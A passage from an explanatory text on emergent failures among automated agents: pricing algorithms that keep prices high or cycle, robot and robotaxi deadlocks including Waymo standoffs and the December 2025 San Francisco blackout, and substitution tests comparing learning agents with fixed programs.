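Even in this price war, buyers pay about 0.77 on average over a cycle for something that costs sellers 0.5. Greenwald and Kephart also tried programs that pick prices at random, using probabilities derived from game theory for this market. The programs in the price war earned about twice as much as the random ones.

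Prices can cycle without software. Harrington (2024) describes petrol prices that repeatedly rise sharply and then fall gradually. Ellison and Snyder (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Pricing Strategies in an Online Market*, found cycles in a year of hourly prices for computer memory. Software lets a seller run a cycle deliberately and on thousands of products at once.

### Coaxing an undercutter upwards

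Sellers on Amazon have done this, according to Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion*. Small price differences matter to them because Amazon puts one seller's offer behind the main purchase button, known as the Buy Box. In Musolff's data, a rival's price cut of 1 per cent would more than halve a seller's demand.

An undercutting rule sets a price slightly below the cheapest rival's, down to a floor its owner has chosen. A resetting rule also undercuts, but once the price falls to a certain level, it jumps back to a high one. The jump raises both prices, because the undercutter has no instruction to stay cheap and moves up to just below the new price.

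Take a product that costs its sellers 20 dollars and of which buyers want $100 - p$ units at a price of $p$ dollars. Everyone buys from the cheaper of two sellers. A single seller with no rival would earn

$$\pi(p) = (100 - p)(p - 20)$$

Profit is highest at a price of 60 dollars, where it is 1,600 dollars. If two undercutters have price floors that their owners chose well, their prices fall to cost, which is 20 dollars. An undercutter and a resetter produce a price cycle, which in Musolff's model averages the monopoly price of 60 dollars. If prices fall by a dollar a step and the resetter loses one step's sales at each reset, his formulas imply that the resetter does best when the cycle runs from about 70 dollars down to 50.

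The evidence from Amazon fits both parts of the model. Automatic pricing helped buyers at first. Sellers who began to use a repricer cut their own prices by about 17 per cent, and prices in those markets fell by about 10 per cent. But when a seller adopted a resetting rule in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent.

Cycling was still rare, even among products with at least one repricer. One reason may be that a second undercutter can block it. If two undercutters each follow the lowest price, they keep tracking each other's low prices while the resetter's price stays high and attracts no customers.

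### Why matching keeps prices high

Cycles disappear if one program matches the other seller's price at once. Suppose one seller of the same product uses a matching program and the other, the leader, chooses a price. At equal prices they share the buyers equally. Without the program, a leader at 60 dollars could cut to 59 and take the whole market, almost doubling its profit from 800 to 1,599 dollars. The rival would have the same incentive, and competition would push the price down to about 20 dollars.

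With the program, the leader always gets half the market, and its profit is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100 - p)(p - 20)$$

Cutting to 59 now lowers the leader's profit slightly, to 799.5, and cutting to 50 lowers it to 750. The leader's best price is 60, which is what a monopolist would charge. It can reach that price without agreeing to anything with the matcher or considering the future. Buyers are 2,400 dollars worse off than they would be at a price of 20. The sellers gain 1,600 of that, and the other 800 is lost because some sales no longer happen.

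The result depends on how quickly the matcher reacts. If it takes a tenth of the time between the leader's price changes, the leader can win the whole market for that tenth by cutting its price by a dollar. A leader that looks no further than its next price change will therefore cut from 60 to 43 a dollar at a time, then jump back to 60 and wait to be matched. This slight delay turns a stable high price into an Edgeworth cycle with an average price of 51.50. The price falls to 28 if the matcher takes half the interval, and almost to cost if it takes the whole interval.

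In a laboratory experiment, Deck and Wilson (2003) let people choose between automatic pricing rules (*Automated Pricing Rules in Electronic Posted Offer Markets*). Undercutting led to prices close to the theoretical prediction, and matching the lowest price led to higher prices. The evidence on shops that promise to match a competitor's price is mixed. *An Experimental Examination of Competitor-Based Price Matching Guarantees* cites one study in which such promises were associated with higher advertised tyre prices, and another in which nearly 44 per cent of them looked unsuitable for keeping prices up. These promises differ from pricing programs because a customer has to notice and claim them, whereas a program matches the price for everyone.

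### Fast shops and slow shops

Real online shops differ a good deal in how quickly they change prices. Brown and MacKay recorded hourly prices for allergy medicines at the five largest American online retailers in that category, from April 2018 to October 2019. Two could change a price within the hour, one changed its prices early each morning, and two changed theirs early on Sundays. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest made 13 and 34 per cent more changes than usual to the same product over the next three days, which suggests that their programs react to rivals.

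The fastest retailer had the lowest prices. For identical products, the retailer that changed its prices daily charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest, and those that changed theirs weekly charged about 30 per cent more. Brown and MacKay nevertheless argue that fast programs raise everybody's prices. A shop that can change its price only on Sunday can expect a faster rival to undercut it by Monday, whatever price it sets. It gains little from a low price, so it sets a higher one. The fast shop then sets its price slightly below that, but still above the competitive level. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) describe the same mechanism in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*.

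In Brown and MacKay's model, fitted to the allergy data, average prices are 5 per cent higher than they would be if all five shops set prices at the same moment. The effect is modest and comes from a model, since nobody has observed these shops without their programs. The price differences could also have other causes, such as different customers.

Besides speed, a pricing program gives its owner commitment, because the owner edits the formula much less often than the program changes the price. A person who has led a rival to set a high price is tempted to undercut it the same day, but the program keeps following its formula. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models one firm with such a program and a rival that cares only about its current profit. In one example, the products are similar but not identical, the firms have no costs, and they would earn the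 most together if both charged 2.

| What the program adds | Its firm's price | Rival's price |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speed nor commitment | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Speed only (instant reaction) | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 |

Either advantage alone raises prices a little, but the two together roughly double them. The program in the last row follows a fixed rule that charges 1.93 if the rival charges 2.15 and responds to any other price $p$ with $(2 + p)/3$, the most profitable response to that price. The rival can't earn more at another price, so it charges 2.15, more than a cartel would. Buyers are worse off than they would be with a cartel. The effect weakens as the number of firms grows, but with ten rivals prices are still 18 per cent above the competitive level.

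This extreme case assumes an instant reaction and a firm that never changes its program, so it marks the limit of what could happen. Some evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from the same company. A study that Harrington cites found that margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. That fits the idea that how the programs react to each other matters, but higher margins alone don't show whether the software followed fixed rules or learned.

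### High prices without threats

The 2025 rule contains a threat because it punishes the rival for leaving the target price. Economists have usually regarded such punishment as essential to collusion, and much of their research has examined whether learning programs can learn it on their own. If punishment is essential, high prices without threats should arise only when some seller fails to maximise its profit.

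*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that pricing programs can keep prices above the competitive level without threatening each other. In its basic model, two sellers with no costs face a buyer who takes the cheaper offer and will pay up to 1. The first seller uses a no-regret learner, a program that over many rounds earns almost as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. The second draws its price at random from a fixed distribution, whatever the first charges.

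Suppose the second seller picks its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the learner charges $p$, it makes the sale with probability $1 - p$, so it earns $p(1 - p)$ on average. This is highest when $p$ is one half, so the learner ends up charging about one half. It then earns 1/4 a round, the random seller earns 1/8, and the buyer pays 3/8 on average, whereas competition would bring the price close to zero. The second seller can earn more by choosing its price distribution carefully. In numerical tests, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found that the average price was then about 0.74, and for some learners neither seller could gain by switching to any other program.

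The first seller learns, so this is not a failure without learning. But a planner given the distribution would compute the same price, so the seller uses learning only to find that price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also proved that when both sellers use no-regret learners of a common kind, prices fall to the competitive level. In this market, replacing one of those learners with a program that never learns raises the prices buyers pay.

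Whether to call this collusion is partly a legal question. American courts have read the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, as requiring an agreement between firms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition (2024)* notes that recent work treats collusion as a narrower case of anti-competitive pricing, in which several firms jointly keep prices up. The firms in the matching example make no such joint effort, but the buyer still pays 60 dollars.

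### The owners behind the rules

One objection is that people chose all these rules and may have learned which ones make money. An owner whose undercutting program has ruined a market will try something else, and Musolff reports that repricing companies developed resetting rules to escape price wars. If a shop and its programmer count as one unit, as Geiger and Halfaker suggested for Wikipedia's bots, that unit has learned to charge more.

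The objection is right about how such rules spread. In Musolff's model, owners gradually switch to the rule that currently pays better, and both rules survive because each does well only against the other. If half the sellers end up with each rule, half of all pairs match an undercutter with a resetter. In the example above, those pairs average 60 dollars and the rest stay at 20, so the overall average is 40. Two undercutters whose owners never reconsidered would have stayed at 20, so the difference comes from people learning over months.

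Learning doesn't explain what pricing programs do from one hour to the next. A program that matches a rival's price will charge 60 dollars when the rival does, whether its owner chose matching after years of experiments or by tossing a coin. The two textbook sellers clearly hadn't learned that their formulas were profitable, since they would hardly have sold a book at the prices the formulas produced.

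The spiral hurt the sellers, and it ended once one of them learned of it. High prices from matching hurt only the buyers, so a seller who learns of them will leave the program alone. It is therefore debatable whether these high prices are an emergent failure. Each program does what its owner specified, and the group fails only if we expect the market to serve buyers too.

### Caps, floors and speed limits

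The simplest remedy for a runaway price is a cap. If bordeebook's program had been capped at $150, profnath's price would have stopped at $149.75. A cap in either program is enough, and an alert that requires a person to approve any unusual price would also work. A cap is much less useful against matching. If the cap in the matching example is $50, the leader charges exactly $50. To bring the price near $20, a regulator would have to know the cost of every product and keep those figures up to date.

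A price floor protects a seller from its own program in a price war, but it can also lead a rival to hold its price just below the floor. In Musolff's model with the same numbers, the resetter earns more by doing this than by cycling if the undercutter's floor is above about 31 dollars. Buyers then pay a little over 30 dollars instead of an average of 60, at least until the undercutter's owner notices that it is selling nothing. A legal floor for every seller would prevent this, since no competitor could go below it.

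A regulator could also forbid programs to use rivals' prices. This would rule out matching, undercutting and the spiral, but two results suggest that it would not be enough. The random seller of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues ignores its rival and still earns well. Greenwald and Kephart tested programs that have no information about rivals or buyers and keep moving their price in one direction until their profit falls, then reverse direction. Five of these drifted up to nearly the monopoly price and earned 0.084 each, out of a possible 0.10. These programs follow a fixed policy by the test used here, because their designer set in advance how they use the last profit figure, though Brown and MacKay call a similar method learning. A ban would also stop a shop from responding when a competitor becomes cheaper for good reasons, such as lower costs.

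Limiting speed looks more promising, provided the limit closes the gap in speed between sellers. In the matching example, the price falls almost to cost when the matcher is no faster than the leader. Slowing only one seller can create a gap and raise prices. Brown and MacKay cite a study by Byrne and colleagues in which a legal settlement raised petrol prices by leaving one retailer unable to quickly observe and react to its rivals' prices.

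Sellers are unlikely to close the gap in speed on their own. Greenwald and Kephart found that a program which reprices faster than its rivals earns substantially more, and they predicted an arms race. MacKay and Brown, in a letter to the British competition authority, noted that in 2021 one repricing company charged $249 a month for a 90-second reaction time and $79 for hourly repricing. So even sellers who use the same company's software can differ in speed.

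An online marketplace could impose equal speed on its sellers, because it controls how often they may change their prices and which software can connect to it. But it may benefit from unequal speeds. In Brown and MacKay's 2025 model, a marketplace that cares mainly about sellers' profits gains by letting some sellers be faster than others, and one that also sells its own goods gains by being the fastest. They quote the US Federal Trade Commission as saying that Amazon has estimated it can detect a price change almost anywhere on the internet within hours for thousands of its most popular products. A common speed limit would therefore probably have to come from a regulator.

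## Why do robots with correct plans block one another?

Robots with correct plans can deadlock, meaning that each waits for another and none can proceed. Suppose a hospital corridor is just wide enough for one delivery robot, and two robots enter it from opposite ends. Each has an accurate map, follows the shortest route and stops when something is in its way. They meet in the middle and stay there until someone removes one of them.

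In a wider corridor the same robots might end up in a livelock, always moving but getting nowhere. If each robot changes sides whenever something blocks its path, both cross to the north wall, meet face to face again, and both cross back. People do this too, but small differences in timing soon break the pattern, and two copies of one program may have no such differences. If each robot instead tosses a coin to choose its side, the chance that they are still face to face after ten tries is about one in a thousand.

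### Four conditions for a deadlock

In 1971 the computer scientist Edward Coffman and two colleagues listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur. They had programs on a shared computer in mind, but the narrow corridor meets all four:

- Exclusive use: a stretch of floor holds only one robot at a time.
- Holding while waiting: each robot stays on its own stretch while it waits for the next one.
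- No forced release: nothing can make a robot give up its place, and neither program includes backing out.
- Circular waiting: the linen robot needs the floor under the meal robot, which needs the floor under the linen robot.

Removing any one condition is enough to prevent deadlock. A wider corridor with a passing rule would end exclusive use, and a supervisor could force a robot to give up its space by ordering it to reverse. Robots that reserve the whole corridor before entering never hold part of it while waiting for the rest. A one-way rule stops robots from meeting head-on, though some then have to take a longer route.

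The best-known way to prevent circular waiting comes from a puzzle about dinner. In 1965 Edsger Dijkstra set an exam exercise about computers competing for tape drives, which Tony Hoare later named the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left and then wait for the one on their right, nobody ever eats. (Researchers have since given the philosophers' part to language models.)

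The solution is to number the forks from 1 to 5 and have every philosopher pick up the lower-numbered fork first. To see why this works, suppose that $n$ agents were waiting in a circle, and let $w_i$ be the number of the fork that agent $i$ is waiting for. The next agent in the circle holds that fork. Because everyone takes forks in ascending order, that agent must be waiting for a higher number, so $w_{i+1} > w_i$. Going all the way round gives

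$$w_1 < w_2 < \dots < w_n < w_1$$

which is impossible. At the table, the philosopher between forks 5 and 1 now reaches for fork 1 first, and if a neighbour already has it, fork 5 stays free for somebody else. The proof works for any number of agents and resources. It does not guarantee that every philosopher gets a fair share of the food.

Numbering is less convenient for robots than for programs. Suppose the corridor has ten sections, numbered from west to east. An eastbound robot can claim them one at a time, but a westbound robot has to claim sections 1 to 9 before it can claim section 10 and enter, so it reserves the whole corridor for its trip. It also takes up floor space while it waits, whereas a program waiting for its first file need not hold anything. If the westbound robot waits right outside the east end, it occupies floor that an eastbound robot needs in order to leave, and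 each robot is again waiting for the other. Altmann and colleagues observed a similar conflict over floor space at a blocked doorway.

### Stuck on an open floor

Robots can also deadlock even when they have plenty of room to pass, because of the rules that keep them from colliding. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) analyses robots that use control barrier functions. Such a function measures how far the robots are from an unsafe state, and the controller limits how fast that margin may shrink. For two robots a distance $D$ apart that must stay at least $D_s$ apart, the function is $D^2 - D_s^2$.

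Each robot also has a preferred velocity, which points straight at its goal. At every instant it computes the permitted velocity closest to the preferred one. When two robots approach head-on, the limit on each one's speed is

$$v \le \frac{\gamma\,(D^2 - D_s^2)}{4D}$$

where $\gamma$ is a setting that makes the controller bolder or more cautious. With $\gamma = 1$ per second and a safety distance of one metre, each robot may do 0.375 metres a second when they are two metres apart, about 0.05 when they are 1.1 metres apart, and nothing at one metre. They slow down, stop at the safety distance, and never reach their goals.

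The two robots could drive around each other without breaking the safety rule. But the controller picks the permitted velocity closest to straight ahead, and standing still is closer to that than moving sideways. It chooses each velocity for the present instant only, so it cannot take a detour now to make progress later.

Grover and colleagues proved that two robots always deadlock in this way if they and their goals lie on one line and each has to get past the other. Setting one robot to drive harder toward its goal than the other does not prevent the deadlock. Three robots with identical settings also deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and their goals lie opposite them, beyond the centre.

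For any number of robots, deadlock means that the forces on each one balance. If robot $i$ is at $p_i$ and its goal is at $g_i$, then

$$k_i\,(g_i - p_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \mu_{ij}\,(p_i - p_j) = 0$$

The first term is the pull towards the goal, with strength $k_i$. The sum covers the robots exactly at the safety distance from robot $i$, each pushing it away with a strength that depends on $\mu_{ij}$. The robots stop because the safety constraints cancel the pull. Grover, Liu and Sycara had already described this balance of forces in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019).

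It is less clear how often real robots would reach such a balance. Two robots must be almost perfectly aligned, and in a test with small wheeled laboratory robots, sensor noise made this so hard to arrange that the researchers had to start the pair in an artificial deadlock. Three of the same robots did get stuck on their own, and somebody had to intervene. So noise alone does not reliably prevent deadlock, at least in larger groups.

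A random nudge might free the robots, but Grover and colleagues point out that it could violate the safety distance, and that the same controller could then lead the robots back into deadlock. The researchers' method lets the deadlock happen and then resolves it with a second controller. When the robots have almost stopped but are still away from their goals, they switch to this controller and circle each other at exactly the safety distance until they have swapped places. Each then drives straight to its goal. The researchers proved that two robots following this procedure never get stuck again, provided their goals are further apart than the safety distance, and tested it on two and three real robots.

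The method needs open floor where the robots can turn, so it would not help in the hospital corridor. It is also hard to extend to bigger groups, because the number of ways to get stuck grows fast. There is one arrangement for two robots, four for three and 18 for four, counting by which pairs are at the safety distance from each other. The researchers' lower bound for $N$ robots, $\tfrac{1}{2}(N+1)(N-1)!$, gives nearly two million for ten. Work on decentralised methods continues, for example in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025).

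### One planner for the whole fleet

A central planner can avoid these meetings by working out all the robots' movements together, which researchers call multi-agent path finding. The standard model, which *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026) sets out for warehouses, divides time into steps and the floor into separate positions. At each step a robot stays put or moves to a neighbouring position. Two robots may not occupy the same position or swap positions in one step. A plan gives each robot a path that obeys these rules, so the planner would hold one robot back before the two met in the corridor.

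Robots that follow a complete plan exactly will all arrive. But real robots run late, and one slipping wheel can upset the timetable. A common remedy is to keep the planned order in which robots use each square but ignore the planned times. Suppose the plan always leaves a square empty for at least one step between two robots. Then a delayed robot only waits for a move scheduled earlier than its own. If the robot making that move is also waiting, it is waiting for a still earlier move. The robots therefore cannot wait for one another in a circle, for the same reason as with the numbered forks, and the earliest unfinished move can always go ahead. This assumes that no robot breaks down completely.

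Good plans take a lot of computation because the robots' choices multiply. With five options each (four directions or staying put), ten robots have almost ten million joint moves at every step, and a hundred robots have about $8 \times 10^{69}$. Planners don't have to check them all, and finding some valid plan is a largely solved problem, according to *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs* (2015). But the paper proves that finding the best plan is NP-hard for each of four goals: minimising the robots' total travel time, the time of the last arrival, the total distance, or the longest distance any robot travels. A method that achieved any of these goals in a running time that grew only polynomially with the size of the problem would also solve a huge range of other problems that quickly, and nobody has found one.

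Finding optimal paths for many robots is hard even on ordinary floor plans. *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs* (Yu, 2015) showed that it remains hard on maps where paths meet wherever they cross, and *Refined Hardness of Distance-Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2022) showed that minimising distance is still hard on an ordinary square grid. These are worst-case results, and a particular warehouse may be much easier.

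### What priority rules give up

Ranking the robots and planning for them one at a time takes less computation, with only one search per robot. Each robot gets the shortest path that avoids the paths of those ranked above it. However, the total travel time may be far from the minimum, and the planner sometimes finds no plan even when one exists.

A corridor has five squares in a row, with a bay beside square 3. Robot A has to go from square 1 to square 5, and robot B from 5 to 1. If A plans first, it drives straight through and reaches square 3 at step 2. B can't be in the bay before step 3, so it can't get past A. If B plans first, A is stuck for the same reason. Yet the robots can pass if A waits one step at the start. B then has time to pull into the bay, A drives by, and A reaches its goal at step 5 and B at step 6. Neither planning order finds this plan, because waiting doesn't help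 A reach its own goal.

Warehouse robots also get new destinations all day. In this "lifelong" version of the problem, the aim is throughput, which *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) defines as the number of arrivals within a given time. Some methods use a fixed rule to choose each robot's next step. *Stress-Relief Annealing* notes that these methods give up guarantees about solution quality in return for speed and scale. Others plan only a short way ahead. In 2021 Jiaoyang Li and colleagues handled up to 1,000 simulated warehouse robots by preventing only the collisions due in the next few steps and replanning regularly. But a jam can begin to form beyond the steps the planner checks.

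*Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) gives throughput for a control method called CGAR on the layouts of six real warehouses, averaged over eight trials each. The last column is the output per robot times the number of robots.

| Robots | Orders per robot per hour | Orders per hour, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.9 | 135 |
| 13 | 14.7 | 191 |
| 17 | 16.4 | 279 |
| 19 | 14.2 | 269 |
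| 32 | 9.5 | 305 |
| 65 | 11.9 | 775 |

The two largest fleets completed the fewest orders per robot. Congestion could explain this, but so could longer trips, and the fleet of 32 did worse than the fleet of 65. A cleaner test would add robots to one layout and change nothing else. On a seventh, artificial layout, 16 robots completed about 17 orders each per hour, and none of the eight runs had a recorded collision.

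Changing the warehouse layout may help more than improving the planner. Only one robot can use a square at each step, so if half of all deliveries pass through the same square, the warehouse cannot complete more than two deliveries per step, however many robots it has. *Stress-Relief Annealing* uses a similar bound to search for layouts that spread out the traffic. Yu concludes from the hardness results that, with many robots, it is better to reduce the number of paths shared by robots travelling in opposite directions, as motorways and flyovers do for cars.

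### Robotaxis face to face

Public streets have no planner that assigns a path to every vehicle, and robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, have blocked one another several times in San Francisco. The cars use trained neural networks to recognise and predict what is around them, so they do not run purely on hand-written rules. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the cars learned anything during these incidents, though the company does learn from them. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KTVU that engineers can correct the software and update the whole fleet at once (*Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*).

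Robotaxis are deadlocked if the chain of waiting, followed from car to car, leads back to the first car. If the chain ends at something else, such as a parked van, the cars have a common cause for stopping and will move once that obstacle is gone.

A video from November 2024 seems to show real cars blocking one another in a circle. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes two Waymos stuck behind a delivery van and a third, coming the other way, that had stopped while trying to pass the van. A fourth was behind the third, so the third could not easily back out. The van narrowed the street, but the oncoming Waymos also occupied the space the first two needed to get past it. The clip does not show how long this lasted.

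The most famous stand-off is a less clear case. On 6 December 2025, three empty Waymos blocked a dead-end street, and a video of them drew more than three million views. Waymo told KTVU that two of the cars had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn. ABC30 reported in *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) that the third came from the other direction and apparently stopped when it sensed them. According to InsideEVs, someone who appeared to be a technician then moved one car so that another could drive off. The cars were in each other's way, but the first two may have stopped because of the collision, as a single car might after hitting a wall.

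Other jams involve far more cars but no circle of cars waiting on one another. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes 23 Waymos that lined up behind a van in San Francisco in November 2026 because a double solid line kept them from overtaking. A single Waymo would have waited too. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that cars idling in holiday traffic that July ran out of charge and then blocked the road for hours. The gridlock caused all the breakdowns, though each dead car also blocked the others.

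### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections. The cars are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the requests for confirmation piled up.

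In a filing with the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they counted as unable to proceed without outside help. Service went well at first, but at about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and the company suspended service at 5:55 p.m. In over 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. City officials and journalists have spoken of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because they mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

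At least three Waymos hindered emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline. At a hearing in March, Waymo said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

Dark traffic lights were the common cause, but the cars also delayed one another by queuing for help from the same operators. Suppose the operators can answer 60 requests a minute but 70 arrive each minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request waits ten minutes for an answer. This part of the failure is emergent because each request is sensible and each car follows its instructions, so a test with one car at one dark intersection would not have revealed it.

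Some of the cars also physically blocked each other. The legal scholar Bryant Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, was struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and notes that operators might have to free particular cars first. If they answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car that still has another stationary car in front of it. The filing doesn't show how common this was, because its total includes stops for ordinary traffic and stops behind other stationary vehicles without separating them.

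Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send requests less often. These measures should shorten the queue in the next power cut, but they don't settle which of two cars should reverse when they meet beside a parked van. Waymo could coordinate its own cars much as a warehouse does, though its planner couldn't control the human drivers between them or another company's robotaxis.

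## Do learning agents fail where fixed programs fail?

Two delivery robots that meet in a narrow corridor may get stuck whether they follow a map or have learned their routes by trial and error. A substitution test, which changes the agents but keeps the interaction structure, would check this by putting a pair of each kind in the same corridor. If both pairs get stuck, the failure does not require learning. The reverse experiment keeps the robots and changes the corridor, for example by adding a passing bay.

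Replacing a fixed program with a learning agent is a good test of whether learning matters only if the two are otherwise similar. The learning agent often also sees more, looks further ahead, or has a slightly different goal, so a change in the outcome may have little to do with learning.

### Traders that bid at random

The best-known precursor of the test comes from economics. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in an experimental market with programs that bid at random. Ladley, who reviewed the method, says the humans were graduate business students. The simulated traders in the flash-crash models derive from these "zero-intelligence" programs.

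The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices and trade when a bid meets an ask. Each buyer's program drew its bid at random between zero and what the item was worth to that buyer. Each seller's program drew its ask at random between the seller's cost and an upper limit. These limits prevented anyone from trading at a loss.

Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the traders' combined gain as a share of the largest gain possible. Suppose an item is worth 10 dollars to one buyer and 6 to another, while one seller's cost is 2 dollars and another's is 7. The largest gain is 8 dollars, from a single trade between the first buyer and the first seller. Random bidding might match the 6-dollar buyer with the 2-dollar seller and the 10-dollar buyer with the 7-dollar seller, for a gain of 4 + 3 = 7 dollars, or 87.5 per cent of the maximum. These traders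 can't do worse than that if they avoid losses and continue until no trade is left.

In the experiments, barring the random programs from trading at a loss was enough to bring the market's efficiency close to 100 per cent. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and does not depend on the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

But efficiency depends only on who trades with whom, and the price divides the gain between buyer and seller. Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that random traders' average price can be far from the theoretical equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and a probability calculation predicts how far.

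For example, suppose five buyers each value an item at 100 dollars, and ten sellers each have a cost of 20. Only half the sellers can sell, so competition should push the price down to about 20. But suppose the traders bid and ask at random, with asks anywhere from 20 to 100. They meet in pairs and split the difference whenever the bid is at least as high as the ask. The average price is 60. All five buyers still get their items, so efficiency is 100 per cent.

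Cliff and Bruten called the original result an artefact of the experimental set-up. They added an elementary form of machine learning to the random traders, and the new programs behaved significantly more like human markets. Sunder later wrote in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023) that some market outcomes are robust to the traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to it. A substitution test therefore supports a conclusion about the outcome it measured, but other outcomes of the same market may need separate tests.

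### Why one percentage can mislead

A single figure for the result of such tests, such as "78 per cent of the harm comes from structure", can hide information, as an invented case shows. The numbers are amounts of harm.

| | Good structure | Bad structure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed agents | 0 | 60 |
| Learning agents | 10 | 90 |

Learners in the bad structure cause 90 units of harm. Starting from fixed agents in the good structure, changing the structure first adds 60 units, and then switching to learners adds 30. Switching to learners first adds 10, and then changing the structure adds 80. Averaging each change's contribution over the two orders gives what game theorists call its Shapley value, which is 70 for structure and 20 for learning. Structure therefore accounts for 70 of the 90 units, or 78 per cent.

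However, 20 of the 90 units appear only when learning and the bad structure are both present:

$$90 - 60 - 10 + 0 = 20$$

The average splits these 20 units equally between the two causes. It would give each cause the same share of the harm in a second case with no joint effect, where fixed agents in the bad structure produce 70 units and learners in the good structure produce 20. But the remedies have different effects in the two cases. Replacing the learners with fixed agents in the bad structure removes 30 units of harm in the first case and 20 in the second. Repairing the structure and keeping the learners leaves 10 units in the first case and 20 in the second.

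Random traders provide a real example of a joint effect. In Gode and Sunder's market, traders whose offers nobody had accepted drew new random prices after each trade. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes these new draws and finds that traders who merely avoid losses no longer make the market efficient. A random buyer who values an item at 10 dollars but bids 1 keeps that bid and will probably miss out, whereas a learning buyer can raise it. Learning is sharply more efficient than random bidding in this version, but slightly less efficient in the version with new draws.

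Whether learning helps or hurts thus depends on one detail of the rules, so no single percentage can describe its effect. Such details are easy to overlook. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the 1993 results and reports that they depend crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the market's protocol.

### The blocked doorway

Altmann and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with agents that move around a grid. In one of their two tasks, a single doorway connects two rooms, and each of two agents has to reach a target in the other agent's room. In the other task, the agents share a set of coins on a quarter circle and should collect them all in as few steps as possible. An agent loses one point for every step and gains 50 for reaching a target.

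One pair of agents were planners, which used a map to compute a short tour of the targets. The other pair had learned by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting their policies to earn more reward. Each learner observed only its own position and the position of the nearest target. No agent of either type took the other agent in its pair into account.

Altmann and colleagues saw learning agents and fixed programs fail in the same way. At the doorway, the agents started equally far from the opening and arrived together, and neither got through before the run ended at 30 steps. In one arrangement of five coins, both agents headed for the same coin. The closer one got there first, and the other then followed it from coin to coin without collecting any. Collecting the five coins this way took 20 steps. Both types showed the same wasteful chasing in 15 of 20 random layouts with two to twelve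 coins.

The fixes changed what the agents knew or how their steps were weighted. For the coins, the planners got a map that weighted steps slightly more heavily in one direction, which removed the tie between two equally short routes. The learners got a new measure of distance that treated a coin as further away if the other agent was on the path to it. In the five-coin example, one agent then collected two coins and the other three. Over all the layouts, the fixes saved at least four steps on average.

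In the doorway task, the planners' fix was uneven step penalties, which sent them along paths of different lengths, and they finished in 16.8 steps on average. The learners finished in 13 with a different fix, an extra target that took one of them on a two-step detour, so the result does not show that learners handle doorways better. In the coin task, the planners needed fewer steps than the learners, with and without the fixes.

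The experiment is good evidence that the failure does not depend on whether a policy came from planning or from training. It is weak evidence about learning in a group, because each learner trained alone and the two met only in the test, when their policies were fixed. Altmann and colleagues compare this to machines from different vendors meeting in a factory. Two learners trained together would have lost points for every step they spent stuck at the doorway, and one might have learned to arrive later. Training was also unreliable, succeeding in only six of ten attempts at the doorway task and nine of ten at the coin task.

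### Foresight in a price war

Learning can eliminate price wars between pricing programs. Greenwald and Kephart's short-sighted programs had endless price wars because each one computed the best price for the present moment. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) describes research at IBM that replaced one or both of two such programs with Q-learners.

A Q-learner estimates, for every price it might charge and every price its rival might be charging, the total

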